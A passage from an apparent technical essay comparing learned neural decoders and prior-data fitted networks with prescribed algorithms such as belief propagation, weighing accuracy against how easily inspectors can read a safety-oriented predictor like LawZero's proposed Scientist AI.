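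Gusev, Aleksandrov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Mamba-Based Message-Passing Neural Decoder for Error-Correcting Codes*, combined learned messages between bits and parity checks with Mamba, a type of network that carries information along a whole sequence with little computation. On messages of 1,056 bits, their decoder was 0.45 dB better than CrossMPT, a leading transformer decoder. But with 1.4 million trained weights, it did slightly worse than 50 iterations of plain belief propagation, which has no trained weights, and CrossMPT did worse than even five iterations.

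The result depends heavily on the code. Belief propagation suits low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few bits. On a 121-bit code of this kind, Gusev and colleagues' decoder made about half as many bit errors as belief propagation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. On a 128-bit polar code, which belief propagation decodes poorly, it made about 1/350 as many. A prescribed algorithm can therefore be a great help or a serious handicap, depending on how well it fits the problem.

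Adding a few learned weights to belief propagation can recover some of the difference. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (Krieg, Bezner and ten Brink, 2026) uses ten decoders, each with 256 weights, on the same message. Training updates only the decoder that currently does best on each example, so the ten learn to correct different errors. Together they gain 0.66 dB over a single belief propagation decoder, although each one became worse on its own.

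*Adaptive Learned Belief Propagation for Decoding Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) describes a small network that reads each received message and chooses the weights for a simplified form of belief propagation. The resulting decoders matched transformer and graph network decoders while using far fewer parameters, but the advantage of learned weights generally shrinks on longer codes.

| Decoder | Compared with | Message length | Gain | Power saved |
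|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Lau and colleagues | Belief propagation | 128 bits | 0.2 dB | 5% |
| Ten weighted belief propagation decoders | One belief propagation decoder | 64 bits | 0.66 dB | 14% |
| Weights chosen for each message | Fixed learned weights | 63 bits | 0.32 dB | 7% |
| Mamba hybrid | CrossMPT | 1,056 bits | 0.45 dB | 10% |

The rows use different codes and error rates, so they can't be used to rank the decoders. *Cross-Attention Message-Passing Transformers for Code-Agnostic Decoding in 6G Networks* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It reports that CrossMPT beat several neural belief propagation decoders on two short codes, and plain belief propagation on two low-density codes, one of them 648 bits long. A version of CrossMPT trained on four codes did only slightly worse than separate networks trained for each code.

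All of these transformers have some built-in structure. CrossMPT's attention lets a bit exchange information only with the parity checks that include it, so its designers supplied the same diagram that belief propagation uses. The comparison is therefore between networks with a prescribed layout and networks with prescribed formulas as well.

Building more of a known algorithm into a network can save a lot of computation. One measure of a decoder for quantum error correction is its threshold, the highest physical error rate at which larger codes still help. In *Logical Neural Belief Propagation for Linear-Complexity Decoding of Surface Codes* (2026), a redesigned neural belief propagation decoder had a threshold of 17.5% and used 0.89 million operations, while a transformer decoder had a threshold of 17.1% and used 604 million. But ordinary neural belief propagation had no threshold and got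 worse as the code grew.

Krieg and colleagues' ten decoders can disagree safely, because ordinary code discards every answer that fails a parity check and uses a simple formula to pick the most likely of the rest. If ten general predictors gave different probabilities that a plan is dangerous, no such formula could identify the best one.

### Textbook algorithms and unfamiliar inputs

A network that follows the right algorithm should keep working when its inputs differ from those in training, which is where unstructured networks have done worst. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. The transformers got almost every graph completely right when tested on random 20-node graphs like those in training. They got almost none right when the graphs were made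 of two separate chains, or of two separate groups in which every node links to all the others in its group, and adding layers did not help.

A network can produce this pattern with a shortcut, predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. In a sparse random graph, such nodes probably are connected. But in a graph of two separate groups of ten, where every node has nine neighbours, 100 of the 190 pairs have no path between them, and the shortcut would get all 100 wrong. The failure depends on the training data as well as the design, and the paper shows that transformers can learn a real algorithm from the right data.

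On inputs similar to their training data, transformers can be the stronger choice. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) found that they beat graph neural networks on connectivity and shortest paths, which require combining information from distant nodes. Small transformers trained for these tasks also beat the much larger language models of the time, which were only prompted to do them.

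That last result has little bearing on today's language models, which can write Bellman–Ford as a short program and run it. The program gives exact answers on graphs far larger than the models could handle by generating each step as text. So for any problem with a known algorithm, leaving the algorithm out of the network loses little capability. An inspector can also read the program, which is easier than checking whether a trained network still runs the algorithm.

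TransNAR, introduced by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, puts the algorithm inside the network instead. A language model receives a problem as text while a neural algorithmic reasoner, trained beforehand and then frozen, processes the same problem as a graph. The language model can use the reasoner's vectors through attention. The combination did considerably better than the language model alone, including on problems larger than those in training. But someone has to supply the graph along with the text, so TransNAR does not solve the problem of turning a question into an algorithm's input.

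### Networks that learn the posterior directly

For LawZero's purpose, the most important competitors are networks that train to output posterior probabilities with no prescribed steps in between. Prior-data fitted networks are the clearest example. A computer repeatedly draws a random problem from a prior, generates a small dataset $D$ from it, and hides one answer $y$. The network, usually a transformer, sees the dataset and the question $x$ and assigns a probability $q$ to each possible answer. Its average logarithmic loss is

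$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\big]=\mathbb E\big[H(p)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big],$$

where $p$ is the true posterior distribution of the answer. The uncertainty $H(p)$ does not depend on the network, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the network towards the posterior, although nobody ever computes the posterior during training.

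Suppose each problem is to predict the next toss of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads in a row, the correct probability of another is 80%. A network trained on millions of simulated coins will come close to 80%, because any other answer raises its average loss. It may do this by counting heads, or in some other way that works equally well on its training sequences. If those sequences had at most 20 tosses, there is no guarantee that the network will give a sensible answer after 2,000. The exact formula, $(h+1)/(n+2)$ for $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, gives the correct probability after any number of tosses.

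TabPFN applies the method to tables, such as patient records in which one column is missing. The version published in 2025 handles up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In classification tests, in a few seconds it beat a combination of the best earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. TabPFN has no factor graph, and an inspector cannot tell from its design what any layer should contain.

Training a network on simulated data requires much less from the designer than belief propagation does. The designer only has to simulate the world forwards, from causes to evidence, whereas belief propagation also needs the variables, the factors and an algorithm that works backwards from the evidence. LawZero's 2025 proposal, which trains a network on examples generated from theories, is much closer to a prior-data fitted network than to belief propagation. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained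 ordinary transformers on data for which belief propagation is exact, the transformers came close to its probabilities. Prescribing the algorithm may therefore gain LawZero little accuracy on familiar questions. The stronger reasons to prescribe it are legibility, and reliability on unfamiliar questions.

### Someone has to supply the model

Kuck and colleagues used 100-variable Ising grids. Each grid has 100 biases and 180 links between neighbours, so 280 numbers describe the whole distribution over more than $10^{30}$ possible states. The researchers chose these numbers and took the grid's structure from physics.

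A Scientist AI would have to answer questions about any statement a person can write. A graph of only a million statements would have about 500 billion pairs that might need a factor, and about 170 quadrillion groups of three. Most statements are unrelated, so most of these factors could be left out, but someone or something has to decide which. Even then, a user could ask about a statement that is not in the graph.

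Often people know which things are connected but not how they affect each other. *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested neural networks on predicting how much engagement Bluesky users' future posts would get. A network that ignored the links between users explained 14.5% of the variation in likes, while a graph neural network that used records of who had quoted whom explained 16.5%. Using the links helped, but no known algorithm computes popularity from such a graph, so the network had to learn the rule in training.

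### What hybrids leave readable

Designers can recover breadth of capability by using a learned network for the parts they cannot supply themselves. How much harder this makes the system to inspect depends on where the network sits and how much information it can pass to the other parts.

| Hybrid | What the learned part decides | What an inspector can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation with weights chosen for each message | A few weights | Every step of the decoding |
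| Mamba decoder of Gusev and colleagues | The content of all messages | Which bits and checks exchange messages directly |
| CRATE-α | Subspaces, both dictionaries | The general form of each step |
| TransNAR | The final answer | The frozen reasoner's training task and weights |
| Language model that writes a program | The program and its input | The program and its input |

The adaptive decoder loses the least inspectability. On messages of 63 bits, its network can influence the result only through five nonnegative numbers, one for each step. An inspector who distrusts these numbers can run the same decoder with fixed weights and compare the answers. The Mamba decoder loses much more. In belief propagation, evidence from a distant bit takes several steps to arrive, so an inspector can tell which parts of the message could have affected a given bit. Mamba spreads information across all the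 bits within a single layer, so the inspector can no longer rule out any part of the message this way.

For a general predictor, the closest equivalent would be a network that builds a small factor graph for each question, and ordinary belief propagation would then compute the answer. LawZero's Explainer already proposes intermediate statements for each question, so it could perhaps propose the variables. The predictor could then answer any question the network can build a graph for, and people could read every variable and table behind an answer.

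Inspectors could not learn what the network had left out by reading it. In the alarm example, a silent alarm lowers the chance of danger from 30% to 9%. If someone had removed the battery, silence would not be evidence of safety, and the correct answer would still be 30%. A graph with no variable for the battery gives 9%, even if its tables are accurate on average and its inference is exact. An inspector would have to think of the battery independently, and missing variables become harder to notice as the predictor covers more subjects.
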